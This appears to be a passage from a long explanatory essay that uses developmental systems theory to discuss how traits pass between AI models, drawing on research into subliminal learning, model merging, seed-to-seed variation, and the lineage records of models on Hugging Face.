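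That conclusion is too strong, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with full fine-tuning in the small open model Pythia-160M. The dip in transfer at low and high ranks also disappears when researchers tune the learning rate separately for each rank and give the higher ranks more data. Most demonstrations already use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), so an experiment can easily stop too early.

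Failures to find the effect are weak evidence against it. Nief and colleagues did not find it in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe trained a Llama 3.1 student that named the teacher's animal in almost every answer.

Another finding by Nief and colleagues has held up better. They trained a student model with an instruction calling it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given that instruction, but in only 0.9% when given Qwen's default instruction. A developer who tests a new model under different instructions from those used in training could easily miss an inherited trait.

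Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the intermediate results it computes as it processes text. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing its lists, nearly all the transfer disappeared. The mechanism also helps predict which traits will fail to transfer. Steering vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't make Qwen favour those animals, and neither did training it on lists from teachers instructed to love them.

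They also claimed that full fine-tuning prevents the effect and that the effect requires an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight. Both claims are doubtful, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA or such an optimiser. Hadley and Gultepe also found the vector in students whose teachers had been steered directly, but not in those whose teachers had only received an instruction. The mechanism may differ between models.

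### Transfer between different models

To test which parts of "the same model" matter, Tang and colleagues used Pythia models that differed in their random starting weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both, and OLMo models that also differed in their pretraining text. Each student had matching controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and how much those students gained over their matched controls.

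| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, not text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: text, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
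| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains far more successes than expected by chance, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. But the effect is about 44 times larger between identical Pythia models than between those with neither property in common. The medians exclude students that failed, so they overstate the usual gain between different models. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after the student had trained for so long that it had become worse at ordinary language.

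The small transfer in these results doesn't contradict the argument from a shared start. "Starting weights" can mean the random numbers before pretraining or the trained weights before fine-tuning, and the argument concerns the weights the student has when it begins to copy. Two Pythia models that began with the same random numbers but were trained on their data in a different order no longer have the same weights by then, so the argument doesn't predict how much will transfer between them.

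In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and among the small Pythia models, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. The preference probably spread this widely because a teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a little extra probability even in text about something else, and any student with a compatible tokenizer can learn from that. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out the names of animals sharply reduced transfer between identical models and almost eliminated it from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

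All the pairs had the same or similar tokenizers, so these experiments can't show whether transfer also works without a shared tokenizer.

The studies are consistent with each other if a trait changes the teacher's output in two ways. Some changes depend on the particular weights of one network, and only a near-copy can learn the trait from them. Others depend on features that many networks share. Blank and colleagues make a similar distinction between the model-specific and model-independent effects of a steering vector. Number lists would then contain mostly the first kind of change, and full probabilities a good deal of the second. Nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to add noise to the teacher's weights and see whether transfer to a different model falls while transfer to a copy with the same noisy weights rises.

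### In the data, in the weights or in both

Control students start from the same weights and don't acquire the trait, so the weights alone don't contain it. A different model learns little from the lists, so the lists alone don't contain much of it either. Most of the trait is in the combination of weights and lists, as with the two-weight network. Here too, which counts as the source and which as the channel depends on whether the lists or the students vary.

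Number frequencies alone can carry some of the signal, though how much varies by model. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists kept none of the teacher's ordering, but they still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia. In OLMo they produced only 5 to 36%, and earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect.

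Transfer also depends on when in pretraining the teacher and student were saved. Tang and colleagues used copies of Pythia saved at different points in pretraining and found that some were better teachers than students. They could predict transfer between any two copies from the same run by multiplying a number for the teacher by a number for the student, with a correction for how close together the copies were. This explained 90 to 97% of the variation in held-out cases. Because the two numbers are multiplied, it makes no sense to ask how much of the transfer comes from the teacher, just as it makes no sense to ask how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

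This is some of the best evidence from AI for Oyama's claim that what a developmental factor means depends on the rest of the system. It is less favourable to the view that researchers can't study inherited resources separately, because Tang and colleagues measured teacher and student separately and could then predict the result.

Students don't copy their teachers' traits very faithfully. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, instructed teachers to favour one of 30 colours, animals or cities, and measured how much each possible answer gained in the student. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, another answer, usually a related one, gained more than the teacher's favourite. By Jablonka and Lamb's distinction between copying and reconstruction, the student reconstructs the trait from what it has already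 learned.

A teacher's behaviour also doesn't fully show what it will pass on to its students, because how the teacher was trained matters too. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on invented documents to make them prefer bears. When the statements about bears came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased, but their students acquired much less of the bias.

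### Small traits and chosen teachers

Most of the traits tested in these experiments amount to saying one word more often. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference for owls from one that is just more likely to mention them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complicated abilities, such as counting letters, can also transfer. Nobody has traced a whole writing style or a broad set of values from teacher to student this way.

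The students also differ greatly from successor models. Every language-model student in these experiments had already been trained and had learned what an owl is. A successor trained from scratch has to learn that first, from a corpus in which the old model's text may be a small part. Experimenters also use a single teacher with one exaggerated trait, whereas developers choose teachers for their ability and mix their output with other data.

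Hidden transfer should therefore matter most when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of a sibling built on the same base. It should matter less when the developer starts again from random weights. Hidden transfer isn't needed to explain how the word "goblin" passed between OpenAI's models, because the reused answers contained it.

### Many generations and several parents

Models can also be trained in a line, each on the output of the one before. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applied population genetics to such lines. An image-generating network first learned thirty kinds of handwritten digit, some of them rare. Gilestro then trained a new network on digits the first had generated, and repeated this for fifteen generations, after which only one kind was left. Each generation is a finite sample of the one before, so rare kinds disappear by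 chance. Adding 10% real digits to each generation kept all thirty kinds.

In an exact simulation, the diversity a line kept depended on the number of real examples, not their share of the data. With m real examples per generation, and many more from the previous model, the line keeps about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity, so ten examples keep 95%. Preserving a particular rare item takes far more real examples. If it makes up one real example in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of including it. These results support extended inheritance, because the real examples are a persistent resource, like the archive of old books, and preserve traits that the line would lose by copying alone.

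Having several parents may not offer another safeguard if the models are averaged. Gilestro argues that averaging brings back a problem Fleeming Jenkin raised against Darwin in 1867. Jenkin objected that if offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage until it vanished. Mendel's discovery that genes pass on whole answered this objection.

Suppose one of four parent models has a skill that appears in 1% of its answers. The table gives the chance that the skill appears at least once in the child's training data.

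| Answers in the child's training data | From one parent picked at random | From an equal mixture of all four | From the parent with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 16% | 22% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

When a skill is rare relative to the sample, averaging four parents is hardly better than using one, because the mixture is four times as likely to include the skill but at a quarter of the strength. Keeping each skill at the level of the parent that has it most strongly avoids this loss, but requires knowing which parent that is. With plenty of data, averaging is much safer than relying on a single parent, so Jenkin's objection applies only to rare traits.

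Developers usually merge models by averaging their weights. This isn't the same as averaging their answers, though a change found in only one of four parents still shrinks to a quarter of its size. Gilestro trained three specialists from a 7-billion-weight model and compared merging them with routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the right one. On hard tasks, the merged model scored 0.41, no better than the best specialist, while routing scored 0.50. On easier tasks, the merged model scored 0.87 and the best specialist 0.81. This gain resembles a benefit of sex that biologists call the Fisher–Muller effect, in which useful variants from different individuals come together in one descendant.

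However, routing is weak evidence for particulate inheritance. It preserves every parent's contribution by keeping all the parent models, which is more like grouping them than producing offspring.

### When models can no longer merge

Biologists usually count two populations as separate species once they can't produce fertile offspring together. Merging two models can also fail, but Gilestro found that the distance between their weights mattered little. Two image classifiers that had learned the same task from different random starts merged almost perfectly after he matched up their internal units. Two others, descended from a common ancestor, had learned different classes of image and forgotten each other's, so each scored about 0.50 on the full set. Averaging their weights produced a model that scored 0.955, even after the two had trained apart for 6.4 times as long as their ancestor had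 trained.

Merging failed because the parent models answered the same question in conflicting ways. Gilestro taught pairs of language models opposite conventions for an ambiguous request to sort a list. Each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25 on these questions, while the merged models scored 0.02 to 0.16. Across 39 pairs of specialists, the share of questions on which the parents disagreed predicted the damage from merging moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.45), but the distance between their weight changes did not detectably predict it.

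Gilestro concludes that the unit of inheritance in a population of models is more a convention than a set of weights. The experiments support the narrower claim that when two parents sort the same list differently, a merged model has to go against at least one of them. This is true whatever the unit of inheritance is. Gilestro also introduced the conflicts deliberately. When he let models diverge without any, no incompatibility arose, so the experiments haven't yet reproduced how species separate through changes that are each harmless on their own.

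A longer experiment complicates the explanation. Three lines of language models each learned a new skill in every generation for six generations. Lines that never merged reached an accuracy of 0.80. Lines that had to merge with a contemporary every generation fell from 0.65 to 0.27, while lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier ended at 0.66. Two of the six skills required different ways of answering a two-way choice, but that conflict did not start the collapse, which still began in the fourth generation when Gilestro saved those skills for the last two. The cause may have been the number of skills each model held or how long it had been training, which increased together.

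## Repeated training runs and the reliability of traits

Developmental systems theory is about the traits that a lineage rebuilds reliably. One successor that resembles its predecessor is poor evidence of reliability, because another run with the same recipe might have turned out differently. One can check by repeating the training run with small changes and seeing how often the trait comes back.

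### Waddington's valleys

In 1942 Waddington introduced the term canalization for the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite disturbances. He later pictured a developing organism as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. If something nudges the ball up the side of its valley, it rolls back, but a hard enough push sends it over a ridge into another valley. The activity of the gene *Fgf8*, which helps shape the face, can fall to about 40% of normal with little effect, but the face changes if it falls further.

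*A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* distinguishes two meanings of "canalization". It can mean a pattern in a population, where individuals vary less than their genes would lead one to expect, or a mechanism that corrects disturbances in one individual. Repeated training runs measure the pattern, but they don't show that a mechanism corrected disturbances in any one run.

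*Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* explains that canalization also concerns the spread of a trait rather than its average. A new training recipe that raises the average score of a set of models by ten points makes the score more canalized only if it also brings the models' scores closer together.

### Reliable outcomes without a plan

The philosopher Ariew proposed that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalized. He accepts that no trait comes from genes alone. But many people think of innate traits as specified by the genes, so his definition could encourage the idea that a reliable outcome must come from a stored plan.

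There are at least two other explanations for a trait's reliability. The same resources may recur every time, as with Gottlieb's ducklings, which can nearly always hear their own calls before they hatch. Or many paths may lead to the same outcome, as when a marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom, although neither the marble nor the bowl contains a description of its route.

In model training, the program moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the loss. The data, the architecture and the definition of the loss together shape that surface. Someone who believes in plans could say that the shape of the bowl is the plan, and here that is almost literally true. But a plan spread over all three factors is very close to what Oyama had in mind when she denied that any single factor contains one.

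A trait that survives a change of seed doesn't depend much on the seed, but it may still depend entirely on the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* recounts that Niko Tinbergen, who had worked with Lorenz, came to accept Lehrman's similar criticism of experiments that raise an animal without some experience. If the behaviour still appears, the experiment shows only that the animal didn't need that experience.

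### A test with repeated runs

A test of canalization for AI models could have three parts, each with a dozen or so runs:

1. Change only the seed that sets the starting weights.
2. Change only the seed that sets the order of the data.
3. Change only the data.

The team then compares how much the trait varies in each part. If the tone stays the same in the first two parts and shifts in the third, it depends on the data but is robust to chance differences between training runs.

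It helps to check which sources of randomness a seed controls. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results from three seeds, but its software applied the seed to the starting weights and not to the shuffling of the data, so all three runs received their examples in the same order. Rounding can also make two runs with the same seed differ, which repeating a run will reveal. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), a small model had a perplexity of 39.54 on the first run and 39.50 on a repeat. The standard deviation between seeds was about 2.25, so rounding explained very little of the variation between them.

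Suppose a team finds that a benchmark score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds and 2 points across data mixtures. If the two effects are independent and simply add, their variances add too:

0.5² + 2² = 0.25 + 4 = 4.25

Seeds then account for 0.25/4.25, or about 6%, of the variance. The total standard deviation is √4.25, or about 2.06 points, rather than the 2.5 points that adding the standard deviations would give.

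The seed figure is realistic. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights, a standard deviation of about 0.25. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) instead varied the seed for randomly selecting documents and found standard deviations of up to 0.56 points.

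Even a 6% share can mislead a team that trains one model on each mixture. The difference between two runs of the same mixture has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap between two mixtures is weak evidence that either is better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project that made this mistake. The team had assumed that rerunning a recipe would give the same score. When it varied the seed, it found that the variation from training was roughly twice the 3.4-percentage-point error from testing on only 1,000 questions, and that some of the differences it had been reporting were too small to mean anything.

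### Where shares of variance break down

The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that it makes no sense to ask how much of one person's height came from genes and how much from the environment, because neither contributes a certain number of inches. The 6% likewise describes a set of runs, not the share of any particular model's score that came from its seed.

The seeds' share also depends on which runs the team compares. If the data mixtures had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that share would have been 50%, even though changing the seed would have had the same effect.

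Interactions are a deeper problem. Suppose two seeds and two mixtures give these scores:

| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 52 | 48 |
| Seed 2 | 48 | 52 |

Both seeds average 50, and so do both mixtures. The usual calculation therefore attributes none of the variance to the seed or the mixture alone and all of it to their combination, even though changing either one moves the score by four points. A team that tested the seeds only with mixture A would conclude that seed 1 was better, while a team that used only mixture B would conclude that seed 2 was better.

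### The same loss with different abilities

Researchers had noticed that seeds mattered in older models. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification, meaning that models trained on the same data can perform equally well on the usual tests but behave differently elsewhere. In 2022 Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of the language model BERT trained with different seeds. Both groups found that the pretraining seed still mattered after fine-tuning.

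van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended this work to models that generate text. They combined 45 new training runs with five existing ones, which gave them ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed also changed which documents shared a training sequence, so it affected slightly more than the order of the data.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same from seed to seed, but the individual answers were less consistent. Agreement between models, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 63%. A model's overall score is therefore a fairly reliable trait, but the set of questions it gets right is not. Some of the disagreement probably comes from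 guessing, since these small models make many mistakes.

Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, which is reassuring about ordinary training at this scale. Both were at the largest size, and the loss jumped suddenly in each. Larger models aren't necessarily more consistent, though. In *Physics of Language Models*, the large differences between seeds remained even when the researchers fixed the data order and changed only the starting weights, although perplexity and scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, were relatively stable.

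*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studied versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model in which only the starting weights or only the data order varied, and tracked which kinds of text contributed most to learning at each stage. The broad pattern held under both changes. Changing the data order may have altered it slightly more, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one seed.

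Yang and Park (2026) give the clearest case of a trait that varies across training runs while the loss stays stable, in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers that differed only in starting weights and data order. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model had to infer the map from the statements.

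Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups.

The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. Picking models by lowest loss hardly helped, because only two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about as many as random selection would give. Median accuracy on the unmixed questions was 0.89, and models that failed on the mixed questions did about as well on the unmixed ones as models that succeeded.

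Yang and Park also took ten runs and paired each one's starting weights with the others' data orders. A run's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. This is close to the two-by-two example above, so nobody could divide the credit for a good run between its starting weights and its data order.

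The difference lay in the models' internal representation of the cities, which is the pattern of activations that a city's code produces. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the activations of a good one, and the poor models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07.

For model lineages, this suggests that an ability that arose by luck in one training run could pass to a successor through copied weights but disappear if the developers retrained from scratch. If a run has a 5% chance of producing the ability, about 19 in 20 retrained successors would lack it, even with the same data and code. Training the successor on the old model's answers might not restore it. However, these were tiny models facing a test designed to be difficult, and a large model trained on text about the same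 places in many contexts may depend much less on luck. Yang and Park did get a similar transfer of ability by copying activations in two Pythia models, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to the map.

### Stages within a run

Canalization applies to the path of development as well as its outcome. In the PolyPythias, accuracy began to rise after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, regardless of seed, and most of the improvement had occurred by about step 100,000. van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. Normal runs went through the states in order and at similar times.

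The two outliers left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell, which looks rather like Waddington's ball going over a ridge. This departure wasn't much use as an early warning, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 steps of a run to reliably predict its final performance from its states.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared training to the growth of an embryo. They studied a transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens. For many tokens in their contexts, they estimated how each head's weights affected the prediction. They then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar patterns across the heads close together, and redrew the map at several points in training.

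At first the map was a thin strip with different kinds of token mixed together. By step 17,500 it had thickened and separated into bands. It thickened because the model was getting better at continuing phrases that had appeared earlier in the text, which several heads handle together. Space characters also formed a fin, arranged by how many spaces came before them, which suggests the model had learned to count spaces.

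Wang and colleagues repeated the work with three more seeds and found a very similar "body plan" each time, although different attention heads did the same jobs. This is good evidence that training can reach the same outcome in different ways. If the training recipe determined which head continues phrases, the same head should have done it in every run.

The evidence comes only from a two-layer network, and the mapping method can distort distances. The fin is probably partly due to the tokenizer, which often makes a space a separate token. All four runs also used the same architecture and the same kind of text, so the experiment can't show which of these produced the common plan.

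### Convergence between different models

Dalla Riva points out that a shared corpus can make unrelated models alike. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture, data or type of input.

Testing this requires a measure of similarity between networks whose internal numbers don't correspond. One approach, used by a measure called CKA, is to give both networks the same inputs, measure how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs, and compare the two sets of similarities. Another is to check only whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. For example, a sentence about a dog might be closest to one about a wolf in both.

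Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that deeper or wider networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. They corrected for this by scrambling the pairing of inputs and measuring how much similarity arises by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence on a common overall pattern disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

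Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can make overall convergence seem to disappear, because researchers apply it to the best score among many layers. They conclude that the question is still open. Agreement about neighbours is therefore the safer finding for now.

Some of the similarity may also have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between networks with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the convergence to shared architecture. Since untrained networks can score this high, a high score isn't evidence of shared knowledge. But training could have erased the original similarity and created a new one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.612 comes from architecture.

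*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. A more modest reading is that models learn similar statistics from whatever generates their data. This is enough for developmental systems theory, which requires only that a resource recur, not that it be Platonic.

Yang and Park's results are hard to reconcile with strong versions of the hypothesis, since their models shared an architecture and a training set but still formed different maps. Perhaps the maps matched in which cities were close together but differed in where they placed the Americas relative to everywhere else. That would be consistent with models matching only in which items they represent as neighbours.

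### Two things that look like canalization

Developers can make a trait look reliable by discarding the runs that lack it. Suppose scores across runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a company keeps only the runs within one point of the average. It will keep about 38% of them, and their standard deviation will be about 0.57 points. An outsider who saw only the released models might think the training recipe was very robust, although the standard deviation across all runs was still 2 points.

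To measure how reliably training produces a trait, researchers need to count every run the company started, as the PolyPythias study did when it included its two outliers. If the company screens its runs in every generation, its released models are consistent and the screening is part of the developmental system, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the training process corrects itself.

Different laboratories may also produce similar models because they use the same data. Canalization requires something to vary while the outcome stays the same. If two companies trained on the same web pages, the similarity between their models may show robustness to differences in staff, code and chips, but it can't show robustness to differences in data. To test for that, one of them would have to train again on different text.

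Researchers could test for canalization as a mechanism by disturbing a training run partway through and comparing it with an otherwise identical, undisturbed run. They could add noise to the weights at the halfway point or insert a batch of garbled text. A trait that moved away from its level in the undisturbed run and then returned to it would fit Waddington's picture much better than a trait that only varies little between seeds.

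Waddington also thought that natural selection had made development stable. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* quotes his claim that development is canalized "in the naturally selected animal". Training recipes have a similar history, since developers tend to keep settings under which runs rarely fail. But developers select for a falling loss and good scores, so there is less reason to expect stability in traits that nobody measures, such as a fondness for goblins.

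A strongly canalized trait is poor evidence that one model descends from another, because an unrelated run would probably have developed it too. An ability that appears in only one run in 20 is better evidence, because a successor that has it more likely got it from copied weights than developed it again by chance.

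## Family trees of released models

Because unrelated models can develop the same traits, a resemblance is easier to interpret with a separate record of which model came from which. Hugging Face asks people who upload models to provide one. Each model can have a model card, a document that describes it and begins with a list of labelled fields. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the "base_model" field names the model or models that a new one was made from. It covers four kinds of descent:

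- fine-tuning;
- adapters, such as the small additions that LoRA trains;
- quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory;
- merging.

All four start from existing weights. Following these fields from model to model produces a family tree.

### Nearly two million models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members. People made 18 models directly from IBM's, but only two of those had descendants. A few other families are nearly 40 generations deep.

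Laufer and colleagues measured how alike two related models were by comparing the text of their records, not their weights or behaviour. They counted the terms in each model's labelled fields, gave rare terms more weight, and scored each pair from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). This part of the study used only the roughly 191,000 fine-tuning links.

Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random. Siblings were also usually more like each other than like their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If each child changed 10% of its parent's traits at random, it would differ from its parent in 10% of them but from a sibling in about 19%. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are directed, so that children depart from their parent in similar ways.

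That may be right, but the records could also produce this pattern. Siblings all name the same base model, while their parent doesn't name itself, so unless the researchers removed that name, siblings share at least one term that the parent lacks. The same software may also have written the siblings' descriptions. About 30% of derived models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The pattern also appears in the full text of the cards, but templates affect that text too.

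They also followed individual traits from parent to child.

| Trait | Amount of change | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 14.98% of parent–child pairs | From commercial and restrictive licences to more open ones |
| Task | Differs in 23% of pairs | From general tasks, such as filling in missing words, to generating text and then to classification |
| Language | Children usually list fewer languages | Towards English only |
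| Model card | The parent's is about twice as long | Towards short, automatic text |

The licence figure comes from about 320,000 pairs of models. Among the 20 most common licences, changes went mostly one way between 140 pairs of licences, and a single ordering of the licences fits 132 of those pairs. Some of these changes may break the original terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the agreement, but when a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rule.

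The language trend also partly reflects which languages developers list. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model for English customer service may list only English, although the model can still write French.

### Models with several parents

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) presents a network of models that manlius, a newsletter about complex systems, described in August 2026 as a "genealogy of models". The paper argues that the network isn't a tree, because a merged model has more than one parent. The part it shows contains about 63,000 models in 28 separate families, with more than 65,000 links. If every model had at most one parent, there would be just under 63,000 links, so at least 2,000 or so connect a model to an additional parent.

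Merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Merged language models also had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by downloads of their descendants. Horwitz and colleagues don't claim that merging caused the difference, which may arise because people choose good models to merge.

The number of generations between two models can be ambiguous when a model has several parents. A merged model might be two generations from an ancestor through one parent and five through another. Its parents may also have contributed unequally, which the base-model field doesn't show. *modelDNA* (2026) presents a way to estimate each parent's share from samples of the weights, tested on merges whose proportions were public.

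Fewer than 30% of models have a documented parent, so Horwitz and colleagues tried to infer the missing links. They assumed that models with similar weights are probably related and that the one uploaded first is probably the ancestor. In recorded pairs, the ancestor was uploaded first 99.73% of the time. In three families with known links, their method found the right parent for 79 to 85% of models.

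The method has to distinguish two patterns that look alike. In a "fan", someone fine-tunes one model several times with different settings. In a "snake", someone uploads copies of a model saved one after another during a single training run, and each copy counts as the parent of the next. By Griffiths and Stotz's standard, the models in a snake are stages of one individual, so a family tree can have more levels than generations.

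Horwitz and colleagues also report some of the best evidence that related models behave similarly. They studied about 17,500 models related to Mistral-7B, only 300 of which had a known score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They predicted a model's score by averaging those of its five nearest relatives with known scores. The predictions had a correlation of 0.885 with the true scores and an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the network. A test score depends on what the model does, unlike the text of a model card. But close relatives may share fine-tuning data and a maker as well as weights, and any of these could explain their similar scores.

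### Architecture changes compared with mutations

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, studied a different kind of descent, in which architectures inherit components from earlier ones through citation and reused code. In this account, a network trained from scratch can have ancestors.

Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 papers published between 2014 and 2024. An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or change one component of a network and measure the effect on performance. Of the 568 that removed a whole component, 68% made performance worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1 to 6% of mutations are beneficial. The distribution of effects had a similar shape in networks and organisms, with many small effects and a few very harmful ones.

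Spiro concludes that the shape comes from the range of possible designs, while the extra beneficial changes come from engineers' deliberate search. The evidence for this is weak. Most of the biological data are simulated from published summaries, because measurements of individual mutations were available for only two of the organisms. Researchers also tend to publish ablations to show that each part of their design is useful, so the published results would include many harmful removals. And if removing a component improves a network, its designers had included something that made it worse, which does not suggest a successful search. Spiro acknowledges that other engineered systems made of separable parts might show the same shape.

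One prediction was that young families of architectures should have more neutral changes, because engineers have had less time to optimise them. Spiro tested this on Mamba and related designs. Of the 38 ablations of these designs, 16% were neutral, compared with 19% of component removals in general. All 23 removals of a whole component were harmful. Six of the ten minor changes, such as new settings, were neutral, compared with 32% across all architectures. Spiro suggests that Mamba's core is already tightly optimised while its settings are not. Spiro proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it depends on those ten minor changes. If the true rate were the usual 32%, six or more of the ten would still be neutral about 6% of the time.

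### Successors trained from scratch

Hugging Face's trees include only descent through copied weights, which is the opposite limitation to that of Spiro's lineages. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the root of a tree as a pretrained model that is not itself fine-tuned.

A successor trained from scratch is therefore the root of a new tree. Laufer and colleagues note that two sizes of Qwen1.5 count as separate families, although Alibaba released both under that name. By the same rule, the base models of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 would be unrelated, despite what Ai2 carried over from one to the next.

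Hugging Face has other ways to record such connections. A "new_version" field can point from an old model to its replacement, and Hugging Face's *Models Frequently Asked Questions* suggests using tags, collections or a note on the card to link versions trained on different datasets. These aren't parent–child links, and the family trees leave them out. Horwitz and colleagues list distillation among the relationships that researchers have yet to learn to trace.

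Comparing weights can reveal undeclared copying. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to *modelDNA*, unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, and no neutral party could check the numbers. Even a perfect weight comparison would find nothing if a company had rebuilt a rival's model from the same data.

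Trees based on behaviour could reveal undocumented relationships between models. *PhyloLM* (2024), an early attempt, compared the tokens that models generate, treating them like variants of a gene. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes a tree of 305 models based on their responses, which revealed some such relationships. But two models can respond alike because of copied weights, distillation or similar training text, and a behavioural tree doesn't show which.

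### Licences and the other channels

A child model gets its parent's licence through people, institutions or software rather than through its weights, which produce the same answers under any licence. The parent's terms may require the same licence, or the person uploading the child may choose it. Software can also copy it automatically. When someone uploaded a fine-tuned model without specifying a licence, an older version of Hugging Face's Transformers library copied the parent's licence onto the new model card.

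This partly supports extended inheritance, because it shows that a resemblance can follow the links in a family tree without passing through the weights. The support is limited because Griffiths and Gray's inherited resources help to rebuild a life cycle, while a licence label doesn't change a network's abilities. The label could still affect the lineage by determining who may build on a model. A ban on commercial use, for example, might mean that only hobbyists make new models from it.

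The trees can't be used to test the stronger claim that a lineage can continue through data, code and working practice alone, because they define descent as copying weights and so leave out any lineage that continues without copied weights. The licences show that there is at least one other channel of inheritance alongside the weights.

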